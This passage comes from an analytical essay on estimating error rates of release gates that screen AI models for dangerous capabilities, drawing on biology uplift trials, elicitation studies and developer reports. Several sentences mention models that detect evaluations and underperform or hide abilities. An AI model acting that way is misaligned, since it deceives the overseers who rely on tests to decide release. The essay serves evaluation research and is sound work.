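If an expert team trying to get dangerous help from models succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and appears to succeed with 10% of safe ones, perhaps because it mistakes textbook facts for real help, the likelihood ratio for a failed attempt is 0.11, meaning that failure is 0.11 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean responses to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the team instead appears to succeed with 85% of safe models, the ratio is 0.67, and even five independent failures are slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the better team. If both rates are 90%, a failure provides no evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

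A high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough to make a good test. If the gate blocks exactly the models on which the team succeeds, the team's success rate against dangerous models, *q*₁, is the gate's sensitivity, and its success rate against safe models, *q*₀, is the gate's false-positive rate.

Evaluators can easily overcount trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different expert to start again without the first expert's notes. Ten such trials on one positive control would show how reliably the team finds the ability in that model, but the gate's sensitivity depends on how often the team finds it across different dangerous models.

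Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never publish the detection rates, which the paper's proposed reporting template would require. The rate at which a gate flags safe models is harder to measure, because someone has to establish that those models really are safe. A developer who can only put an upper limit on that rate can still calculate the minimum amount of evidence a clean result provides.

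A positive control can mislead if it shows its ability more readily than other dangerous models would. Models may also underperform when they detect a test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

### Abilities that weak tests miss

Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and weak elicitation is a straightforward cause of false negatives. An early attempt to describe its effects mathematically came from Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They placed dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and gave each level a test sensitivity *r*, the rate at which tests detect danger around that level. The estimated danger of a model is the highest level that any test detects. If a model's true level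 is *y* and the threshold is *y**, the chance of failing to notice that it has crossed the threshold is

exp(−(total of *r* between *y** and *y*)).

With a threshold of 5, a true level of 10 and a constant rate of 0.5, the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. Suppose the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, where tests are much weaker because nobody has built good ones for such severe dangers. The chance of missing the crossing then rises to about 41%. If the threshold is well inside the weakly tested region, the chance is over 80%. Bova and colleagues worry that competition between companies would produce this pattern by leaving less time and money for tests of the most severe dangers.

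These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, and found the actual sensitivity difficult to infer. They also assumed that tests never produce false positives, so their model can't show whether a more aggressive set of tests would block too many safe models.

More recent experiments show that elicitation makes a large difference on some tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and a token budget limits how much a model can read and write during a task.) Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last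 Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose by a similar amount. Scores on a software test and a medical test barely changed, so a low score doesn't always mean that the budget was too small.

The cybersecurity results matter most for a release gate. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A smaller budget would have underestimated every model, and even this one didn't show the limit of their abilities. The models learned whether each attempt had succeeded, which helps them, but real attackers often find that out too. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A gate that keeps the same budget may therefore miss more of what each new generation can do.

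Tokens are only one part of elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools often succeed with better support. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that refusals and broken infrastructure can hide an ability, and recommends that people clear such obstacles during a small number of realistic trials. A few trials can be enough because one well-documented success shows that a model has an ability. Labels for capable models are therefore easier to get than labels for incapable ones, since no number of failures quite proves that an ability is missing.

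Correlation may not reveal weak elicitation. Suppose the example gate's developer halves its testing effort, and every model's score drops by one standard deviation. If the threshold stays the same, the gate's sensitivity falls from 80% to 44%, and it misses between five and six of the ten dangerous models instead of two. Because every score drops by the same amount, neither the correlation between scores and danger nor the area under the ROC curve changes. A set of positive controls tested with the same reduced effort would reveal the problem, because the gate would let more of them through.

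## Biology uplift trials as a check on capability scores

An uplift trial is the best independent check on a gate's decisions about biology, short of actual misuse. Researchers randomly assign people to work either with AI models or with only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the result as performance with the model divided by performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

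Uplift trials are a step closer to a real attack than benchmarks are, because they measure what people can do with a model's answers and not just what the model can answer. Someone who succeeds in a trial would still need a motive, materials and a place to work before they could cause harm.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work. The researchers ran it for Active Site, a research nonprofit, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

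Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. Four participants with access to AI models and five without completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
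|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA measurement (extra) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the group with models did better on four of the five tasks. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

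The main result is weak evidence because so few people finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed it. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

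Given that nine people finished in all, a split of four with models and five without is about 0.42 times as likely if models double the odds of finishing as if they make no difference, so someone who began with even odds between those two possibilities should still give the doubling a probability of about 30%. For a tripling of the odds, this likelihood ratio is about 0.17. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large effect in mid-2025 but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

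Most experts had expected a large effect. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for their paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast of completion | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
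| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All respondents | 27% | 12% |
| **Actual result** | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The survey also indicates how closely respondents think laboratory success is tied to harm. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, they put the chance at 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double their initial estimate of the risk. These are opinions, but they suggest that trials are relevant to danger and that laboratory uplift overstates the increase in risk.

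### Similar models, written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices many of the same models and found a large effect. Their 57 participants answered biology questions or worked on programming and planning problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest, and did no laboratory work.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to just over 17% with models, which is about 3.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

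Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift trial also test the model by itself, and Zhang and colleagues' results show why. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. So even on a written test, the benchmark score overstated how well these novices did with the models' help.

Laboratory work adds further obstacles. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions use the vocabulary of experts, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one, and those who used the models more were no more successful in cell culture. Participants with and without access to models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

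### How far the 2025 results still hold

Newer models could change the trial's result a lot if the problem was bad advice from the models, but would change it little if the main obstacle was hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reanalysed the trial and found evidence that bad advice explains part of the result.

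The reanalysis covered the cloning task, which begins with a planning step that needs only a computer. In the original coding, 56 participants with access to models had requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. According to their notebooks, only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded. This higher figure probably overstates how often novices in general would succeed with a workable plan, because the people who found one may also have been better in the laboratory.

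Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle badly worded questions better and no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They conclude that a new trial could show more uplift. They base this prediction on transcripts, and no novice in the reanalysis worked with a 2026 model.

Newer models still make mistakes that a novice would miss. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of experimental planning, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than any other model, but only 30.6%. Failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required could see their flaws.

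Experts may gain more than novices from the same model because they can correct its plans. Anthropic has measured experts' gains in written trials. Biologists with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, did about twice as well on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, experts' scores rose from 0.37 to 0.64 with a model's help, though even the best plans had flaws. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise company trials, including earlier ones by Anthropic, for small samples and missing control groups, so the finding that models help experts is more reliable than the exact ratios.

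The 5.2% completion rate with models is therefore out of date as an estimate of what models can do for novices. The 6.6% rate without models should stay accurate for longer, and it settles a question that had widely divided experts. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis and had already misjudged the first trial.

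Some biologists think the low completion rates offer little protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

### What counts as an error

In mid-2025, a gate that blocked every model that beat most virologists on a written test would have blocked OpenAI's o3, which participants in both trials could use. According to an essay for METR by one of the laboratory trial's authors, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Whether blocking it would have been a mistake depends on the criterion, the outcome that makes a model count as dangerous.

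| A model is dangerous if | Ratio found for models of 2025 | The block is |
|---|---|---|
| novices complete the laboratory workflow five times as often | 0.79, and very probably below 2.7 | a false positive |
| novices complete it twice as often | 0.79, and very probably below 2.7 | probably a false positive, but uncertain |
| novices answer twice as many written questions correctly | about 3.5 | a true positive |
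| experts do twice as well at planning | about 2, for a slightly newer model | possibly a true positive |

The model, the score and the decision are the same in every row. (All four criteria ignore safeguards, so they say only whether the model is over-threshold.)

Changing the criterion for a dangerous model can change a gate's error counts even when its decisions stay the same. In the 1,000-model example, the gate blocks 107 models, of which 8 are dangerous. If those labels came from novices' success in the laboratory, a broader criterion that also counts help to experts might add 50 dangerous models, of which the gate had blocked 42 and released 8. The gate would then have 57 false positives instead of 99 and 10 misses instead of 2, so its total errors would fall from 101 to 67. Correlation would be no more stable, since phi would rise from 0.23 to 0.59.

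A developer therefore has to choose the criterion before counting errors, and should base that choice on the threat model. The laboratory trial fits OpenAI's threshold for novices fairly well, because its participants were novices and its control group used the internet without language models. It fits Anthropic's threshold less well, because most participants had not yet earned the undergraduate science degree that the threshold assumes.

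Neither threshold covers trained biologists, who may benefit first because they ask better questions and catch more mistakes. A gate that triggers only once novices succeed could therefore trigger late. Past attackers have also had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees. But novices far outnumber experts, so a small rise in novices' success could add more potential attackers than a large rise in experts' success. A developer that worries about both groups needs a separate criterion and error count for each.

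Trials with experts are harder to run, according to the METR essay, because experts are difficult to recruit, success in new research is harder to define than success in an established procedure, and such work needs stricter oversight. The essay's author wants researchers to start piloting designs now.

The laboratory trial also differed from a real attack. Participants had only eight weeks and could not ask other people for help, so a determined attacker might do better. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

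### One trial is one case

The laboratory trial had 153 participants, but it provides at most one data point for judging a gate, because each gate decision is about a model. More participants only make the label for that one decision more reliable. Even that label is hard to assign to a single model, because participants could switch between models from three companies and two new models became available partway through.

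One trial gives a single point on a graph of benchmark scores against uplift, which is not enough to calculate a correlation. Two trials with different results always give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points. Zhang and colleagues' trial cannot serve as the second point, because it measured a different outcome on largely the same models. If researchers ran ten comparable trials and found a correlation of 0.70, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.13 to 0.92.

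Error rates are no easier to estimate. If a trial confirms that a model is dangerous and the gate had blocked it, the gate's miss rate could still be as high as 95%, by the formula for a record without misses. After two such models, the limit is 78%. Both 2026 papers also concern leading models, which a gate based on benchmark scores would have blocked, so the papers provide no evidence about the models it would have released, where any misses would be.

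Vaccaro and colleagues propose running uplift trials on some models and fitting a regression that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores. Researchers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores alone, and reserve further trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This is sensible in principle, but a regression with five benchmarks and a constant will fit any six trials perfectly, even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift. The regression needs many more trials than benchmarks to make meaningful predictions.

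Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative and that recent progress is concentrated in the hardest ones. If every new model scores near the maximum, the scores cannot predict differences in uplift between models.

### Cost and delay

More trials are affordable. The METR essay puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so testing an additional model adds little. The author considers skilled staff the main bottleneck, since the trial took four people more than a year.

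Time is a bigger problem, because an uplift trial of this length can't serve as the gate for each release. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials in biology and other fields. The interviewees described the difficulty of running trials while conditions keep changing: models change during a study, people in the control group increasingly use AI in daily life, and users become more skilled. Freezing the model version that participants use makes the result easier to interpret, but the model may be obsolete by the time the result is published. Researchers also did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies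 discussed, for commercial or security reasons, so any public comparison of scores and uplift will lack some of the few existing data points.

The METR essay proposes that developers keep using benchmarks for each release while researchers run in-depth trials about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still mean what developers think they mean. At that pace, ten trials would take five years, and the relationship between scores and uplift would probably change during that time. Each trial could still reveal a large error, as the first one did when its results contradicted most of the forecasts.

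The proposal also depends on developers being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than its scores suggested, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, provided it has already built them. The author therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. If a model's weights are already public, a trial result would come too late to correct the mistake.

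## What a report on a release gate should contain

With few labelled models and at best two uplift trials a year, no developer can state its gate's error rates exactly. It can still publish the ranges it has and show which decisions they support. That takes six steps:

1. Define what makes a model dangerous, and name the pool of models that the gate screens.
2. State the gate's sensitivity and false-positive rate, each with an interval and the labelled models behind it.
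3. Work out the expected misses and false positives per 1,000 models at several base rates.
4. Compare these with releasing every model, blocking every model and an equal-rate lottery.
5. Give the range of loss ratios for which the gate is worth having.
6. Name the findings that would lead the developer to move the threshold.

### An invented gate

Suppose a developer uses a gate to screen new frontier models before general release. It counts a model as dangerous if a small criminal group without specialist skills could use it, with its planned safeguards in place, to take over a well-defended hospital network. Outside testers have tried this with 80 models on replica networks and found 20 dangerous and 60 safe. The gate, which doesn't use their results, blocks 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 3 of the 60 safe ones.

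The sensitivity is therefore 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%, and the false-positive rate is 5%, with an interval from 1% to 14%. Both intervals assume that the cases are independent. When cases are related, Kaur recommends publishing both the exact interval for the actual counts and an interval from a statistical model that accounts for the dependence.

The next table gives the expected results per 1,000 models. Each range in brackets runs from the result using the best values in both intervals to the result using the worst.

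| Base rate | Misses | False positives | Errors of the gate | Release-all | Block-all | Equal-rate lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (0.1–3) | 50 (10–139) | 51 (10–142) | 10 | 990 | 67 |
| 3% | 3 (0.3–10) | 49 (10–136) | 52 (10–145) | 30 | 970 | 101 |
| 10% | 10 (1–32) | 45 (9–126) | 55 (10–158) | 100 | 900 | 208 |
| 30% | 30 (3–96) | 35 (7–98) | 65 (10–194) | 300 | 700 | 422 |

At a base rate of 30%, the gate makes fewer errors than releasing every model, even if both of its error rates are as bad as the intervals allow. At 1%, it can at best match releasing every model. A sample of 80 labelled models is too small to tell which makes fewer errors at 3% or 10%. The gate does better than the lottery in every row, but so does any gate with a positive phi, so this comparison is only a minimum check.

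The developer can calculate one window for the loss ratio L from its best estimates and a narrower one that holds for every pair of error rates inside the intervals.

| Base rate | Window at the best estimates | Window for all rates in the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5 to 941 | 20 to 266 |
| 3% | 1.8 to 307 | 6.7 to 87 |
| 10% | 0.5 to 86 | 1.9 to 24 |
| 30% | 0.1 to 22 | 0.5 to 6.3 |

If the developer is confident the base rate is between 3% and 10%, anyone who puts L between 6.7 and 24 can rely on the gate. If the base rate could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, no value of L falls within all four of the narrower windows.

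Suppose the developer believes 3% of models are dangerous and decided before testing that L lies between 20 and 100. The best estimates support the gate throughout that range, but the narrower window ends at 87. If the gate were tested on another 20 dangerous models and again caught 18, that limit would rise to about 117, and the window would cover the whole range.

For the last step, the developer also needs error rates at neighbouring thresholds. Suppose a lower threshold would have blocked 19 of the 20 dangerous models and 12 of the 60 safe ones. At a base rate of 3%, it would prevent 1.5 more dangerous releases per 1,000 models and block about 146 more safe models, which is worthwhile only if L is above 97. At a base rate of 10%, L only has to be above 27. A developer who puts L at 50 should keep the current threshold at a base rate of 3% and lower it at 10%. This advice is fragile because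 the gain in sensitivity comes from a single model.

The developer should also commit to replacing the test if almost every new model scores above the threshold.

### What developers publish

Developers describe their criteria in some detail. OpenAI, for example, rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

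Readers also need to know whether a result describes the model alone or the model with its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most companies at the time reported results for only one of the two. In their tests, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

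Reports give error rates much less often than criteria. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic set cut-off scores in advance, above which it would call a biology result notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with a cut-off of 0.80, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions where the cut-off was the experts' average of 0.221. In a third test, it had to design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all the criteria for one of ten viruses, and the lowest level of concern required all ten. Anthropic warned that the automatic grading could pass designs that would not work and reject some that would. The biology section gives no estimate of how often a dangerous model would score below a cut-off, or a safe one above it.

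The cut-offs also did not decide the more serious question of whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could not, mainly because specialists and other testers found its ideas unoriginal and its strategic judgment poor. The median rating biology experts gave its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0.

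Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the corresponding decision for the next model but asked what higher score would have changed it. Anthropic does not fix its evaluations in advance, and it concedes that developers may disagree widely about what a good risk assessment is. But a developer could still publish the error rates of whatever procedure it ended up using.

Reports often state their conclusions in words rather than probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a certain kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely", although one of its arguments for this supports only "somewhat unlikely". METR (2026) was "uncertain" whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. Such wording is honest but hard to use in a release decision. If L is 100, releasing a model is right only if the probability that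 it is dangerous is below about 1%, and "very unlikely" could mean 0.5% or 5%.

Outside reviewers can still test the reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic was less confident about its strongest unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture" increases in capability. A finding like that should lead a developer to replace the test.

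### Two reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to earlier reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports. None of the companies had specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. Specifying that evidence is close to the sixth step above.

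Reed and colleagues also show that the choice of test version can hide a model's improvement. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version of a virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that the test's developers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The checklist covers individual tests but not the decisions based on them, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria without estimating how often its gate is wrong.

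Kaur comes closer with a template of 22 fields, which a developer fills in for each model and each type of harm. They include:

- the exact number of independent trials and of harmful results;
- how often the procedure finds the harm in models known to have the capability, and how often it appears to find it in models without it;
- the loss ratio and the prior odds behind the standard of evidence;
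- the likelihood ratio that the test achieved, and the strongest claim it supports.

If the harm may be too rare to show up in any feasible test set, the developer has to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. The template covers one model at a time, so a gate report would also need to describe the pool of models, give the expected error counts and compare the gate with other policies.

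Published figures are rarely enough to fill in even the simplest fields of such a report. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one endpoint with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why the unit of counting matters. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the number could be anywhere from 4 to 20. The unreported rate per response matters more to users, because they receive responses.

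Developers pay attention to false positives when they have plenty of cases. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A filter handles a huge number of requests, so its mistakes are much easier to count than those of a gate that is applied to a few models a year.

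### What correlation is still good for

A developer has to choose a test before setting a threshold, and without a threshold there are no error rates to compare. Correlation, or the area under the ROC curve, is the natural measure at this stage. Both also make better use of a small sample because they take every score into account. If scores are normally distributed, splitting them at the median lowers their squared correlation with any other quantity by 36%.

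Correlation also helps with ranking models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer can compare a new model with one it has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer may not need more expensive tests. For this purpose, the Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities and still distinguish between the best models.

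Anthropic uses such comparisons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it noted that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release. Anthropic also explained that it gave Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those of two earlier models because Sonnet 5 was less capable at cyber tasks than either of them and much less capable than Mythos 5.

However, if the reference model in a ranking was a miss, every model that a developer clears by comparison with it may be a miss too. Overall rankings can also hide a narrow new ability. The Forum warns that a model with a new way of helping in the laboratory may need thorough testing even if its general scores are unremarkable.

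The third use is spotting redundant tests. The developer should calculate the correlation among safe models only, or among dangerous models only, because two good tests correlate in a mixed pool just by both giving dangerous models higher scores. Suppose each test separates the two groups by two standard deviations and the tests' errors are independent. The correlation between the tests is still 0.50 if half of the models are dangerous, and 0.04 if 1% are. A developer who looked only at the mixed pool could discard a test that was adding a lot of information.

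The developer can run this check using only safe models. The check may rule out some benchmarks that are best for ranking, because two tests that closely follow general capability are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Guessed base rates and false precision

One objection to the procedure is that its numbers look more exact than they are. A count per 1,000 models suggests a long record, but a company that releases ten frontier models a year would need a century to release 1,000. The base rates are also guesses. Kaur similarly admits that when calculations rest on assumed harm rates, the broad conclusions hold across the plausible range but the specific percentages do not.

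A report that omits the base rate still relies on a guess about it. If the invented developer sets L at 100 and releases every model that passes, then, given its best estimates of the error rates, it is acting as if fewer than 8.7% of models were dangerous. Publishing that figure lets others dispute it.

For a single decision, the guess at the base rate only needs to be an average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each seems. This is because a policy's expected loss is linear in the base rate, provided the gate's error rates don't depend on it. Someone who considers 1% and 5% equally likely should act as if the base rate were 3%.

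But the average can depend heavily on an unlikely extreme, and hardly anyone can say whether the chance of that extreme is 10% or 2%. Someone who gives a 90% chance that the base rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50% has an average of 5.9%. At the best estimates, that lowers the upper end of the window for L from 941 to about 152.

A bigger weakness is that the intervals cover only sampling error. They are valid only if future dangerous models resemble the 20 in the test, and they don't account for a model that hides its abilities during testing. A developer can describe this risk and try worse error rates, but it can't calculate a confidence interval for it. The table is most useful for finding which conclusions hold under a wide range of assumptions. For the invented gate, the advantage over release-all holds at all the error rates in the intervals when the base rate is 30%, but not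 when it is 10%.

### Degrees of danger

Another objection is that a yes-or-no label doesn't show how dangerous a model is. Two almost identical models can fall on opposite sides of the line, while a barely dangerous model counts the same as one that could kill millions. For example, doubling the pace of progress can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3, but a label would reduce that range to a yes or a no.

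A release decision is only partly a yes-or-no choice, because developers can also add safeguards or restrict access. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for new biological weapons but still gave it broader safeguards than it gave weaker models.

It is better to divide dangerous models into bands by severity and report the gate's sensitivity for each band. At a base rate of 3%, 30 of every 1,000 models that the hypothetical gate tests are dangerous. Suppose releasing each of 27 of them would be 20 times as bad as needlessly blocking a safe model, and releasing each of the other 3 would be 1,000 times as bad. The following three gates all have a sensitivity of 90% and block 5% of safe models.

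| Share of the 3 worst models blocked | Share of the other 27 blocked | Expected misses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 3 | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 403 |
| 50% | 94% | 3 | 1,579 |

The single error count is the same in every row, but the loss in the last row is more than eleven times the loss in the first. The objection is therefore valid for a report that gives only one sensitivity.

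Bands make the shortage of labelled models worse, though. If 4 of the developer's 20 dangerous models are in the worst band and the gate blocked all 4, its miss rate for that band could still be as high as 53%. Correlating scores with a continuous measure of harm would avoid the bands and use all 20 models, but someone would first have to quantify the harm each model could do. The chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 disagreed widely even on a five-point scale.
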